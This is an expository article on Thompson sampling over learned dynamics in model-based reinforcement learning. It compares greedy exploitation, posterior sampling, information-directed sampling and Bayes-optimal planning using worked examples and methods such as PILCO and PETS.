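# Thompson sampling over learned dynamics in model-based reinforcement learning

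## Learned dynamics models and the problem of collecting data

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns to act from the rewards its actions bring. It starts without knowing how its environment responds to its actions, so it has to gather its own training data by acting. Gathering data can do damage, since a robot wears out its joints and a bad manoeuvre can break it. Thompson sampling over learned dynamics is a rule for choosing which data to gather. The agent keeps a probability distribution over possible models of its environment, draws one model at random, acts for a while as though that model were correct, and then updates the distribution with what happened. The more obvious rule of doing whatever looks best on average can stop producing useful data.

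### The model-based loop

At every step the environment is in a state s, which for a robot arm might be the angles and speeds of its joints. The agent picks an action a, such as a set of motor torques. The environment then moves to a new state s′ and the agent receives a reward r(s, a). *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) formalises this as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action alone. A policy π is a rule that picks an action in each state. In the episodic setting, the agent acts in episodes of H steps, where H is called the horizon, and the environment returns to its starting state s₀ after each episode.

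Model-based methods estimate how the environment responds to actions and use that estimate to plan, whereas model-free methods learn a policy or the value of actions directly from rewards. Model-based methods are appealing because they can need less real experience. Bayrooti, Ek and Prorok (2024) note in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Thompson Sampling* that many popular algorithms need millions of real interactions. In *SOMBRL*, by contrast, Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) had a radio-controlled car learn a difficult parking manoeuvre from 20 real attempts.

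Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020), in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*, write the environment as

sₕ₊₁ = f(sₕ, aₕ) + ωₕ

where f is the unknown dynamics function, h counts the steps of an episode, and ωₕ is random noise that averages to zero. The return of a policy π under dynamics f is the total reward it can expect in one episode:

J(f, π) = E[ Σₕ r(sₕ, aₕ) ], with aₕ = π(sₕ) and h running from 0 to H − 1.

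The expectation averages over the noise. If the agent knew f, the task would be an ordinary control problem, namely to find the policy π* with the highest J(f, π). Since it does not, it runs a loop:

1. Choose a policy with the help of the current dynamics model.
2. Follow that policy in the real environment for one episode and record the H transitions (s, a, s′).
3. Refit the dynamics model to all transitions recorded so far.
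4. Return to the first step.

A planner computes a good policy for a given model. Some planners train a policy on simulated episodes before the real one starts, while others plan during the real episode. PETS, a widely used method from 2018, samples many action sequences at every step, scores each by the reward the model predicts, carries out only the first action of the best sequence, and plans again from the state the environment reaches. Replanning makes the agent less vulnerable to errors in the model, because each new plan starts from a real state, but Curi and colleagues found this approach too slow for real-time use.

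The planner searches for policies with high predicted return, so it favors those whose return the model overestimates. Only better data from the states and actions where these errors occur can correct them, but the data come from policies chosen using the model. Each choice of policy therefore affects both the reward earned in the current episode and what the model can learn before the next one.

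### Epistemic uncertainty and aleatoric noise

Suppose the agent drives a toy car along a table with a single motor command between 0 and 1, always from the same line. At command 0.5, ten runs end between 29 and 31 centimetres out, because the wheels slip a little differently each time. The agent has never tried command 0.9, so the car might go 50 centimetres or it might stall. The scatter at 0.5 is aleatoric noise. More runs would give a more precise average, but any single run could still land up to a centimetre from it. The ignorance about 0.9 is epistemic uncertainty, and a few runs would remove most of it. An agent that wants to learn should therefore seek out epistemic uncertainty and ignore aleatoric noise. On a very slippery patch of table, results stay unpredictable even after the agent has nothing left to learn there.

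"Aleatoric" comes from the Latin *alea*, a roll of dice, and "epistemic" from the Greek *episteme*, knowledge. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) argues that the distinction has a clear meaning only relative to a chosen model. It uses the example of a coin toss, which looks like pure chance but which someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict better than chance. Similarly, if the car had a sensor for wheel slip, some of what used to be noise would become something to learn. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, add that machine-learning researchers use "epistemic" for several different mathematical quantities and often switch between them. In model-based reinforcement learning, once the designer has settled what counts as the state, the dynamics equation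 removes most of the ambiguity, so that uncertainty about f is epistemic and ω is aleatoric.

### A probability distribution over functions

To act on epistemic uncertainty, the agent needs to represent it, and the Bayesian way is to use a probability distribution over candidate functions f. This distribution is called the prior before the agent sees any data and the posterior after the agent has taken the data into account. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in the *Regression* chapter of their textbook on Gaussian processes, describe the noise-free case as drawing functions from the prior and discarding every one that disagrees with the observations. The remaining functions are draws from the posterior. Nobody computes the posterior this way, because almost every draw would be discarded.

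The calculation has an exact answer when the prior is a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions such that the function's values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A Gaussian process is specified by a mean function, commonly set to zero, and a covariance function, or kernel, k(z, z′), which gives the covariance between the function's values at z and z′. In a dynamics model, an input z is a state-action pair (s, a). The usual example of a kernel is the squared exponential, exp(−½|z − z′|²), which is close to 1 for nearby inputs and close to 0 for distant ones. It encodes the assumption that similar actions in similar states have similar results.

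After n recorded transitions, the posterior at any input z is again Gaussian, with mean and variance

μₙ(z) = k(z)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

σₙ²(z) = k(z, z) − k(z)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(z)

Here y is the vector of the n recorded outcomes, k(z) is the vector of covariances between z and the n recorded inputs, K is the n × n matrix of covariances among those inputs, I is the identity matrix, and σ², with no subscript, is the variance of the aleatoric noise. If the state has several coordinates, each has its own pair of formulas.

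The mean is a weighted sum of past outcomes, with the most weight on outcomes from inputs similar to z. The variance σₙ²(z) is the prior variance k(z, z) minus the reduction due to the data. Two properties of this variance matter for exploration. It depends on the inputs the agent has visited but not on the outcomes y, so the agent can calculate in advance how much an experiment would reduce it. It also measures only uncertainty about f, so predicting the next state requires adding the noise variance σ².

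For example, let k(z, z) = 1 and σ² = 0.1, and suppose the agent has one record, an outcome of 0.5 at input z₁. At z₁, the posterior mean is 0.5/1.1, about 0.45, and the variance has dropped from 1 to about 0.09. At an input whose covariance with z₁ is 0.6, the mean is 0.27 and the variance 0.67. Far from z₁, the mean is still 0 and the variance still 1. After ten records at z₁, the variance there is about 0.01, but the noise variance stays at 0.1 no matter how many records the agent collects.

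Such models can do well on real hardware. Rasmussen and Williams describe predicting a joint's torque from the motion of a light, flexible, hydraulic robot arm with seven joints (the dynamics in reverse). Relative to the variance of the target, the squared error was 0.104 for a physics-based model of rigid bodies, 0.075 for linear regression and 0.011 for a Gaussian process. The comparison is slightly unfair to the physics-based model, whose parameters came from a much larger dataset than the one used here. Gaussian processes become harder to use as data and dimensions grow, so many systems instead train an ensemble of neural networks on resampled data and use their disagreement in place of σₙ(z).

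### Why greedy exploitation is a poor way to collect data

Given a posterior, the natural policy is the one with the highest return averaged over it. This is greedy exploitation:

π = argmax over π of E[ J(f, π) ], with f distributed according to the posterior.

PETS and the earlier PILCO, which uses Gaussian processes, both average predicted return over the plausible dynamics f. This keeps the agent from choosing a policy that looks good only under one unlikely f. Averaging is the right choice in the agent's final episode, but in earlier episodes it ignores the value of what the agent would learn from the data it collects.

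Curi and colleagues show the consequence by shrinking the problem until only the choice remains. Let an episode last one step, let the state be a single number, let the reward be that number, and let the policy be a constant action θ. The agent collects the state it starts in plus the state it lands in. The noise averages to zero, so

J(f, θ) = s₀ + f(s₀, θ)

and the average over the posterior is s₀ + μₙ(s₀, θ). Greedy exploitation therefore picks the θ with the highest posterior mean. The variance σₙ² has vanished from the decision, and an action the agent has tried a hundred times competes on equal terms with one it has never tried.

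In the earlier example, the prior mean is 0 everywhere, the first θ the agent tries is worth 0.5, and some distant θ is worth 2. If the first outcome is 0.5, the posterior mean is 0.45 at that θ and lower everywhere else, so the agent tries the same θ again. After ten tries the mean there is about 0.5, which gives the agent even more reason to repeat it. The agent earns 1.5 less than it could in every episode from then on. If the first outcome had been −0.5, the mean would have dropped below zero around that θ, and the agent would have tried other choices until something beat zero. The agent settles on the first choice that looks better than the prior mean, even if much better ones exist. An unlucky run of noise could still make it switch, but that becomes less likely with every repeat.

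The example depends on its simplifications. If the reward is convex in the state, uncertain outcomes are worth more on average, so even a greedy agent favours them, and some designers have shaped rewards with this in mind. Setting the prior mean far too high would also make the agent try every option, but nobody would believe that prior. Greedy exploitation finds the optimum in some problems, including control of linear systems with quadratic costs.

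Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, worked out when a greedy agent succeeds and when it fails if the set of candidate models is finite, and their result covers episodic reinforcement learning. Their greedy agent acts on the single most likely model instead of an average. It can get stuck if there is a decoy, a wrong model whose best policy is suboptimal in reality and which matches reality on everything the agent would observe while following that policy. In the one-step example, a function that matches the true f at the repeated θ and lies below that value everywhere else is a decoy. If a decoy exists, then for some starting data there is a positive probability that the agent follows the decoy's policy forever, and its expected regret, the reward it loses by not following the optimal policy, grows in proportion to the number of episodes. If none exists,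 regret grows only logarithmically, but then the problem is so easy that almost any sensible algorithm succeeds. The theorem's weakness is that the probability of getting stuck can be very small. However, in their examples of one-step choice without side information, decoys exist for almost every instance.

With learned neural models, the failure can be complete. Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models*, built an agent whose planner adds to the reward a term for the information a plan should yield about the model. They then made the agent greedy by removing that term, without changing the model or planner. The four tasks give a distinct reward only near the goal. The table gives the share of steps each agent spent in the goal region in its tenth episode, averaged over ten runs, with a random policy for comparison.

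| Task | Random policy | Greedy agent | Same agent with information term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum swing-up | 3% | 0% | 75% |
| Mountain car | 32% | 0% | 38% |
| Acrobot | 3% | 0% | 21% |
| Cart-pole swing-up | 5% | 89% | 89% |

On three tasks the greedy agent did worse than acting at random. Every plan it could simulate fell short of the goal and had the same predicted reward, so the planner could not improve on any of them and the agent stayed near its starting point. On the acrobot, a two-link pendulum, it had visited 0.2% of the cells of a grid over the state space by the tenth episode, compared with 17% for the full agent. The random policy's 32% on the mountain car overstates how well it does, since the car can come to rest inside the goal region and stay there. Cart-pole avoids the greedy agent's problem because random actions swing its light pole through the upright position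 in half of all episodes, so the agent finds the reward without deliberate exploration.

Most model-based agents in use are greedy and rely on randomness in the planner or the policy to find anything new. Sukhija and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of greedy methods, since the better-founded methods have required heavy computation. The two principled alternatives are optimism and posterior sampling, which is another name for Thompson sampling. An optimistic agent chooses the policy that does best under the most favourable model still compatible with the data, so an untried action stays attractive until the data show otherwise. A posterior sampling agent draws one model from the posterior at the start of each episode and follows that model's optimal policy, so it takes an untried action with roughly the posterior probability that the action is best.

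## The posterior-sampling rule

Posterior sampling and greedy exploitation start from the same posterior and differ only in how they choose a policy from it. A posterior sampling agent draws a new sample each episode, and all of its exploration comes from the variation between samples.

### The algorithm

The agent starts with a prior p(f) and an empty dataset D₀. In each episode k = 1, 2, …, K it takes four steps:

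1. Draw a dynamics function from the current posterior: fₖ ~ p(f | Dₖ₋₁).
2. Compute the best policy for that function: πₖ = argmax over π of J(fₖ, π).
3. Follow πₖ in the real environment for H steps and record the transitions (s, a, s′).
4. Add the transitions to the data to form Dₖ, and update the posterior with Bayes' rule: p(f | Dₖ) ∝ p(f | Dₖ₋₁) · Πₕ p(sₕ₊₁ | sₕ, aₕ, f).

The product in step 4 is the probability of the new transitions if f were the true dynamics, so functions that predicted them well gain weight. If the agent does not know the reward function either, it draws that together with f, which amounts to drawing a whole environment model Mₖ. If several policies are optimal for the same draw, Putta and Tulabandhula (2017), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Initial Pure Exploration*, have the agent pick one at random. The agent keeps fₖ until the episode ends, so that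 all its actions belong to one plan. With a Gaussian process or a neural network, step 1 is the hardest of the four to carry out.

### From clinical trials to reinforcement learning

The idea is older than reinforcement learning. Thompson (1933), in *On the likelihood that one unknown probability exceeds another*, developed methods for comparing treatments using small samples, to help plan further research. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, trace the algorithm to this work on dividing patients between two treatments in a clinical trial. Such a problem is now called a bandit problem, in which each episode consists of one choice among actions whose average rewards the agent does not know. Researchers mostly ignored the method for decades, though several rediscovered it independently, until experiments showed how well it performed.

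Strens (2000), in *A Bayesian Framework for Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to environments with states. At the start of each trial, the agent samples a "hypothesis", a full table of transition probabilities and rewards, from its posterior. It then finds the optimal policy for that hypothesis by dynamic programming, which repeatedly updates estimates of each state's value, and follows that policy for the rest of the trial. Strens expected the same approach to work with continuous states but noted that it would be hard to represent a continuous transition function and to compute returns from a sampled one. These are still the main difficulties when the model is a learned function.

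Strens called the method Bayesian dynamic programming. In *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013) renamed it posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL) and proved a regret bound, one of the first for an algorithm not based on optimism. They changed the name because the method is neither Bayes-optimal nor a direct approximation of the Bayes-optimal policy. *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (2016) explains that the old name invited confusion with dynamic programming over the agent's beliefs, which does give the Bayes-optimal solution.

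### Probability matching

Given the data so far, the true f and the sampled fₖ have the same distribution, because the posterior describes the agent's beliefs about f and fₖ is a draw from it. Write π*(f) for the policy that is optimal under f. Applying the same function to two quantities with the same distribution gives two results with the same distribution, so

P(πₖ = π | Dₖ₋₁) = P(π*(fₖ) = π | Dₖ₋₁) = P(π*(f) = π | Dₖ₋₁).

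The agent therefore follows each policy with the probability that the policy is optimal under the agent's current beliefs, a property called probability matching. These probabilities depend on the agent's prior, so they will be far off if the prior is badly wrong.

The agent never has to calculate each policy's probability of being optimal. Putta and Tulabandhula use a test environment with ten states in a row, two actions and ten steps per episode, which allows 2¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, or about 10³⁰. No computer could list them all with their probabilities. Drawing one model and solving it by dynamic programming takes very little time, and it selects each policy with its probability of being optimal.

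Russo and colleagues show the effect on a small bandit with three actions, each of which pays 1 or 0. The agent has tried the first two a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and the third five times, with two successes. A greedy agent picks the first action and will probably keep doing so. A posterior sampling agent picks the three actions with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. It effectively stops trying the second action, which is almost certainly not the best, and keeps testing the third, whose success rate could still be above 0.6.

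### A safe action and a risky one

Suppose each episode is a single choice between two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 0.6. The risky action gives a reward of 1 with a fixed unknown probability p and 0 otherwise, and the agent's prior for p is uniform between 0 and 1.

A greedy agent compares averages. The mean of a uniform p is 0.5, which is less than 0.6, so the agent takes the safe action. That action provides no information about p, so the agent makes the same choice in every later episode.

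A posterior sampling agent draws a value pₖ and takes the risky action if pₖ exceeds 0.6. Under the uniform prior this happens with probability 0.4. What happens next depends on the result:

- After one failure, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density by 1 − p, which gives the density 2(1 − p). The probability that p exceeds 0.6 is then (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16.
- After one success, the density is 2p, and the probability is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64.

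Both densities are beta distributions. After w successes and l failures, the posterior is Beta(1 + w, 1 + l), so the agent only has to keep two counts. Before the first try, success and failure are equally likely, so the expected probability after it is the average of 0.64 and 0.16, which is 0.4, the same as before. Each result changes the agent's beliefs, but the change the agent expects before seeing it is zero.

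An agent that knew p would earn the larger of p and 0.6, which averages 0.68 over the prior. The greedy agent earns 0.6, so it loses 0.08 in every episode. The posterior sampling agent earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.56 in its first episode and loses 0.12. It does worse than the greedy agent at first, but its loss per episode shrinks towards zero as it learns p. If p is really 0.9 but the first try fails, learning is only delayed, because the agent has a 16% chance of trying again in each following episode and so waits about six episodes on average.

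In this example, the agent samples p, a guess about the environment, rather than a simulated payoff. Russo and colleagues warn that people often confuse the two. Suppose the agent has tried the risky action 1,000 times and found that p is close to 0.5. Every draw of p is now near 0.5, so the agent almost never takes the risky action again. If it drew a simulated payoff instead, it would draw a 1 half the time and take the inferior action in half of all episodes forever. The same applies to dynamics. The agent samples f to represent its epistemic uncertainty, while J(fₖ, π) still averages over the aleatoric noise ω.

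### Random noise and Bayes-optimal planning

The most common way to make a greedy agent explore is to add noise to its actions. An ε-greedy agent picks an action uniformly at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the greedy action. The noise does not depend on what the agent knows. In the three-action bandit above, the agent splits its random trials evenly among all the actions, including the second, which a thousand trials have already ruled out.

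The waste from random exploration grows with the number of options. Russo and colleagues simulated a commuter who learns travel times on a road network with 184,756 possible routes. The posterior sampling agent's travel times soon approached those of the best route. The ε-greedy agents learned far more slowly, because a randomly chosen route is rarely informative.

Posterior sampling does not win every such comparison. Strens tested it against several agents, including one that also learned a model but explored by sometimes taking the action it had tried least. On a five-state problem where actions sometimes misfire, the optimal policy earns 3,677 per 1,000 steps. In the first 1,000 steps, posterior sampling earned 3,158 and the least-tried heuristic 2,855. Q-learning, a model-free method, earned 1,594 with occasional random actions and was still earning about 1,600 per 1,000 steps after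 8,000 steps. In a maze with 264 states, however, the heuristic earned 1,508 in the first 20,000 steps and posterior sampling only 750. By the eighth block of 20,000 steps, both earned about 1,860. A good heuristic can be faster for a while when there are many models left to rule out, but someone has to design it, whereas posterior sampling requires only a choice of prior.

Bayes-optimal planning goes further in the other direction. A Bayes-optimal agent treats its beliefs as part of the state and plans how they will change. Lee, Hou and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian Residual Policy Optimization*, write this as the ordinary Bellman equation, which defines the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the value of the best continuation, except that each continuation now includes an updated belief. In the safe-and-risky example, let Vₙ(w, l) be the highest total the agent can expect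 from n remaining episodes after w successes and l failures, and let m = (w + 1)/(w + l + 2) be the mean of p. Then V₀ = 0 and

Vₙ(w, l) = max{ 0.6 + Vₙ₋₁(w, l), m·[1 + Vₙ₋₁(w + 1, l)] + (1 − m)·Vₙ₋₁(w, l + 1) }.

The first term in the braces is the value of taking the safe action, and the second is the value of taking the risky action and using the result. With three episodes left and no data, the risky action is worth 1.783 and the safe action 1.8, so the agent takes the safe action. With four left, the risky action is worth 2.433 and the safe action 2.4, so the agent takes the risky action, because three later episodes are enough to benefit from a success. The table gives the probability that each agent takes the risky action. The Bayes-optimal agent has four episodes in total, and the ε-greedy agent has ε = 0.1.

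| Agent | At the start | After one failure | After one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ε-greedy | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Posterior sampling | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Bayes-optimal, four episodes | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The greedy agent never reaches the last two columns on its own. The posterior sampling agent takes the risky action with probability 0.4 however many episodes remain. Even in the last episode, when information is worthless, it earns 0.04 less on average than the greedy agent. It explores because it acts on guesses that may be wrong, without estimating what a trial would teach it.

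### Information that no optimal policy collects

The main objection to posterior sampling follows from probability matching. If an action is not optimal under any model the agent considers possible, its probability of being optimal is zero, so the agent never takes it, however much it would learn from taking it.

Suppose one of eight doors hides a reward of 1, which stays behind the same door in every episode, and all eight doors are equally likely at first. In each episode, the agent either opens one door or takes a ninth action, which gives no reward but reveals the winning door. The optimal policy in each of the eight possible models is to open the winning door immediately, so a posterior sampling agent never takes the ninth action. It opens a random door among those it hasn't ruled out until it finds the reward. The number of mistakes is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 7, and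 each mistake loses a reward of 1, so the agent loses 3.5 on average. An agent that takes the ninth action first loses only 1, because it opens the right door in every later episode.

With N doors the losses are (N − 1)/2 and 1, so posterior sampling loses 499.5 with 1,000 doors. Lee and colleagues build a version with states, in which the agent walks down a binary tree of depth d to one of N = 2ᵈ leaves. One leaf has a pot of gold with a reward of 100, and every other leaf has a tiger with a reward of −10. At the start, the agent can sense where the gold is for a reward of −0.1. With eight leaves, the Bayes-optimal agent loses 0.1. The posterior sampling agent makes 3.5 mistakes on average and loses 110 on each, for a total of 385. Each extra level of the tree roughly doubles this loss. Changing the tiger's reward from −10 to −1,000 would not change the agent's behaviour, because every model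 it samples specifies where the gold is, so it expects to meet no tiger. For a robot that can break, ignoring the consequences of a wrong guess may be a bigger problem than searching slowly.

Ordinary actions can also provide this kind of information. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, describe a problem in which one of d components is valuable and the agent can bet on one or more of them. A bet spread over m components earns a reward of 1/m if the valuable one is among them. The optimal policy bets everything on the right component, so a posterior sampling agent tests components one at a time, which for 1,024 components can take about 1,024 tries. Betting on half of the remaining candidates each time finds the right one in 10 tries, and each such bet has the same expected immediate reward as a single guess. Optimistic agents also take only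 actions that could turn out to be best, so they fail in both examples too, and the objection is not a reason to prefer optimism.

How much the weakness matters for learned dynamics depends on the task. A robot practising a movement observes the true dynamics along the path it takes, and a policy that is optimal for a wrong fₖ tends to produce states that fₖ did not predict. The weakness matters more when the useful observation lies off the path of every plausible optimal policy. Lee and colleagues give the example of an arm reaching for an object on a shelf 0.35 metres wide. Until the arm takes a sensing action, its reading of the object's position has a standard deviation of 5 metres. But each sampled model fixes the object's position, so sensing has no value under that model.

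### Cheaper than planning over beliefs

The alternative, planning over beliefs, is usually impractical. It was easy in the safe-and-risky example because two counts described the belief. With learned dynamics, the belief is a distribution over functions, and every possible next state leads to a different belief. A planner would have to consider all of these beliefs for every step of every remaining episode. Strens describes the required calculation as an intractable integral over courses of action, and Russo and Van Roy note that even storing the Bayes-optimal policy is generally infeasible. Posterior sampling replaces this with an ordinary planning problem for one known model per episode, which existing planners already solve.

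Russo and Van Roy designed information-directed sampling for the cases where this replacement loses too much. For each action, the agent computes the expected regret Δ, which is the reward it expects to lose by taking that action instead of the best one, and the information gain g, which is the expected drop in its uncertainty about which action is best. It then picks the action, or a random mixture of two actions, with the lowest ratio Δ²/g.

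In the eight-door problem, the agent starts with 3 bits of uncertainty, since three yes-or-no answers identify one door out of eight. Opening a door finds the reward one time in eight, which removes all 3 bits. Otherwise, seven doors remain and the uncertainty falls by only 0.19 bits, so the average information gain is 0.54 bits. The expected regret is 7/8, so the ratio of squared regret to information gain is about 1.41. The ninth action has a regret of 1 but gains all 3 bits, so its ratio is only 0.33, and the agent takes it.

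*Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) reports that information-directed sampling often outperforms Thompson sampling, sometimes dramatically. Its information ratio is never higher than that of Thompson sampling in the same state of belief, so regret bounds based on the ratio also apply to it, but this does not guarantee lower regret on every problem. Information-directed sampling also looks only one decision ahead, and it can be computationally demanding when there are many actions or the information gain is hard to compute. Both are usually true in reinforcement learning, where each "action" is a whole policy. Russo and Van Roy developed fast methods, some of them approximate, for particular kinds of bandit and left efficient versions for other problems to future work.

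Information-directed sampling changes how the agent gathers information, while other variants change what it tries to learn. Putta and Tulabandhula consider an agent that can practise before its rewards count. Posterior sampling works poorly here because the agent eventually almost always follows the policy it already believes is best and learns little about the others. Their agent follows the optimal policy of the first model it samples with probability β. Otherwise it keeps sampling until it finds a model with a different optimal policy, and follows that policy. On the ten-state chain, β = 0.25 came closest to the optimal policy for a given amount of practice, well ahead of β = 1, which is ordinary posterior sampling.

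Value-equivalent sampling addresses the opposite fault, that a posterior sampling agent can try to learn too much. Arumugam and Van Roy (2022), in *Deciding What to Model*, imagine an environment made of N smaller ones that all respond to the same action, where the n-th gives a reward of at most 1/n per step. The hundredth can add no more than 0.01 per step, but a posterior sampling agent keeps exploring until it has learned that one too, because the exactly optimal policy depends on it. Value-equivalent sampling instead has the agent aim for a simpler model that leads to nearly the same decisions. Two models are value-equivalent, for a given set of policies and value functions, if they always give the same expected immediate reward plus expected value of the next state. Only the true model qualifies if the set includes every policy and every value function, but simpler models can qualify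 if the set is smaller.

The agent sets a tolerance for error and looks for the simplification that keeps the fewest bits about the true environment while staying within that tolerance. *Between Rate-Distortion Theory & Value Equivalence in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes a small change to the algorithm, adding a step between steps 1 and 2 that compresses the sampled model so the agent can plan with the compressed version. Arumugam and Van Roy prove a Bayesian regret bound for this method in any environment with episodes of fixed length. The smaller learning target requires the agent to solve an extra optimisation problem in every episode, because the best compression depends on the current posterior.

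## Why one sampled model is kept for a whole episode

A posterior sampling agent could draw a new function from the same posterior before every step instead of keeping fₖ for the whole episode. Both rules make the same prediction for any single step, but an agent that redraws at every step can need hundreds of times as many episodes to learn the same fact. Planners also draw functions when they simulate the future, and redrawing during simulation causes a different problem.

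### Marginal and joint predictions

A marginal prediction is the probability distribution of a single outcome. A joint prediction is the distribution of several outcomes together, including how much one reveals about the others. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with two agents who predict coin tosses. The first believes that the coin lands heads with probability 2/3 on every toss, independently. The second believes that the coin always lands heads, with probability 2/3, or always lands tails, with probability 1/3. Both give tails a probability of 1/3 on any single toss, so no test that scores one toss at a time can distinguish them. For ten tails in a row, however, the first agent's probability is 1/3¹⁰, about 1 in 59,000, while the second's is still 1/3.

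The second agent's tosses depend on each other only because the agent does not know the coin. An unknown dynamics function f links the steps of an episode in the same way. If a toy car goes further than expected on one push, it will probably go further than expected on the next similar push, because the same f governs both. Drawing a new f for each step removes this link but leaves every one-step prediction unchanged.

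The link between outcomes matters whenever a decision depends on several of them. Wen and colleagues describe a service that recommends two films out of four to a viewer who is equally likely to be one of two types. The first film almost always pleases one type and the second almost always pleases the other, so each has a 50% chance of success. The other two films each have a 62% chance. A service that judges films one by one picks the two with a 62% chance, and the viewer dislikes both more than 10% of the time. If it recommended the first two, the viewer would almost always like one of them.

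Wen and colleagues also prove that, when rewards lie between 0 and 1, an agent that picks the best action according to its own joint prediction loses at most √(2d) in expected reward. Here d is the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are) between the exact joint prediction and the agent's. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) proves that even a predictor with perfect marginals can lead to decisions no better than random guesses.

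### A corridor with unknown controls

Suppose the agent stands in the middle of a corridor that runs ten steps in each direction, with a reward of 1 at the right-hand end. In each episode it makes ten moves, each by pressing button A or B. Either A moves it right and B moves it left everywhere in the corridor, or the controls are swapped everywhere. The agent gives each possibility a probability of 1/2 and updates its beliefs only between episodes.

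If the agent draws one model for the whole episode, it presses the same button ten times and reaches the reward if the draw matches reality, which has probability 1/2. If it draws a new model before every move and presses the button that goes right in that model, each press is correct with probability 1/2, independently of the others. It then reaches the reward only if all ten presses are correct, which has probability 1/1024. Any single press has the same distribution under both rules.

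In this corridor, a single move shows what the buttons do, so both agents know the controls from the second episode on. Redrawing does harm for much longer when the agent learns nothing until it reaches an end. Suppose it knows the controls but not which end holds the reward, and both ends are equally likely. An agent that keeps one draw walks to one of the ends and knows after its first episode where the reward is. An agent that redraws before every move, and heads for the end the latest draw favours, reaches an end with probability 2/1024, so it takes 512 episodes on average to find out. Updating its beliefs after every move would not help, because it sees no evidence about the reward in the middle of the corridor. Russo and colleagues use a chain of this kind to show that redrawing at every step makes success exponentially unlikely as the chain grows. Researchers call exploration that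 carries a plan through many steps deep exploration.

Keeping one sampled model for a whole episode also delays the agent's use of new data. In the version with unknown controls, an agent that sampled the wrong model walks left for ten moves, even though the first move showed that the model was wrong. An episode should last long enough for the agent to finish a plan, but any extra length adds to this delay.

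### Redrawing inside the planner

A planner that scores policies by simulating them also needs a rule for how often to draw a new function. In the corridor with unknown controls, suppose it simulates ten presses of button A. If it keeps one function for each simulated episode, half of the episodes end at +10 and half at −10. If it draws a new function at every step, each step goes left or right at random. The position then follows a random walk whose endpoint has a standard deviation of √10, about 3.2, and only one episode in 1,024 ends at +10.

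If the agent redraws the model f while acting, it cannot commit to a plan. If it redraws f while planning, its real actions stay coherent, but the uncertainty about f averages out. This happens because independent errors partly cancel over many steps, whereas a persistent error does not. The planner then treats epistemic uncertainty as aleatoric noise. A correct simulation draws the noise ω afresh at every step and holds f fixed.

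*On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (Hewing, Arcari and colleagues, 2019) shows how large the error from redrawing at every step can be in a system whose next state is 0.95 times the current state, plus an unknown offset θ, plus noise. If θ is constant, its effect accumulates, and the standard deviation it adds to the state approaches 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 times that of θ. If the simulation redraws θ at every step, the factor is only 1/√(1 − 0.95²), about 3.2, so redrawing understates this part of the uncertainty by a factor of about six.

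The same comparison applies to Gaussian processes. The posterior covariance between f at successive states is usually not zero, but a simulation that redraws f at every step treats it as zero. How much this matters depends on the kernel's length scale, the distance over which values of f stay similar. With a long length scale, Hewing and colleagues' Gaussian process behaved like the system with a constant offset. With a very short one, f at the next state was almost unrelated to f at the current state, so redrawing did little harm. Dynamics models usually assume a smooth f, and redrawing is harmful in that case.

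A planner can also avoid the error without drawing a whole function in advance, by treating each simulated transition as one more observation so that later draws agree with earlier ones. *Prediction with Approximated Gaussian Process Dynamical Models* (2020) describes the simulated past states as acting like noise-free training data. Many planners redraw without conditioning on earlier draws because this takes less computation.

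### What PILCO and PETS sample

PILCO in effect redraws the model at every step, although it computes its predictions analytically instead of by sampling. *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* (Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen, 2015) describes it as building on the idea of treating model uncertainty as noise. At each time step, PILCO passes a Gaussian distribution over states through the Gaussian process, averaging anew over both the uncertain state and the unknown f. The result is generally not Gaussian, so PILCO replaces it with the Gaussian that has the same mean and variance (moment matching) before the next step. Applied to the corridor, this would give a single bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 3.2, whereas the correct prediction is two points 20 steps apart.

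Gal, McAllister and Rasmussen, in *Improving PILCO with Bayesian Neural Network Dynamics Models*, note that PILCO therefore underestimates uncertainty about later states. Their variant, Deep PILCO, simulates many particles, each representing one possible course of the episode, and each particle keeps its own neural network weights for the whole simulation. But after every step, Deep PILCO fits one Gaussian to all the particles and redraws their positions from it. A particle whose network moves right can then end up on the left. In the corridor, this breaks the link between a function and the places it leads to, so the standard deviation is again 3.2. Gal and colleagues found the refitting step crucial in practice because it penalises policies under which the predicted states split into separate groups, which often precedes a loss of control.

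*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua et al., 2018) introduced PETS, which uses an ensemble of five networks as a rough posterior and simulates 20 particles per action sequence. In the TS1 variant, each particle picks a network at random at every step, while in TS∞ it keeps the same network for the whole simulation. TS∞ can therefore separate aleatoric uncertainty, which is the spread among particles that share a network, from epistemic uncertainty, which is the spread between the averages of different networks.

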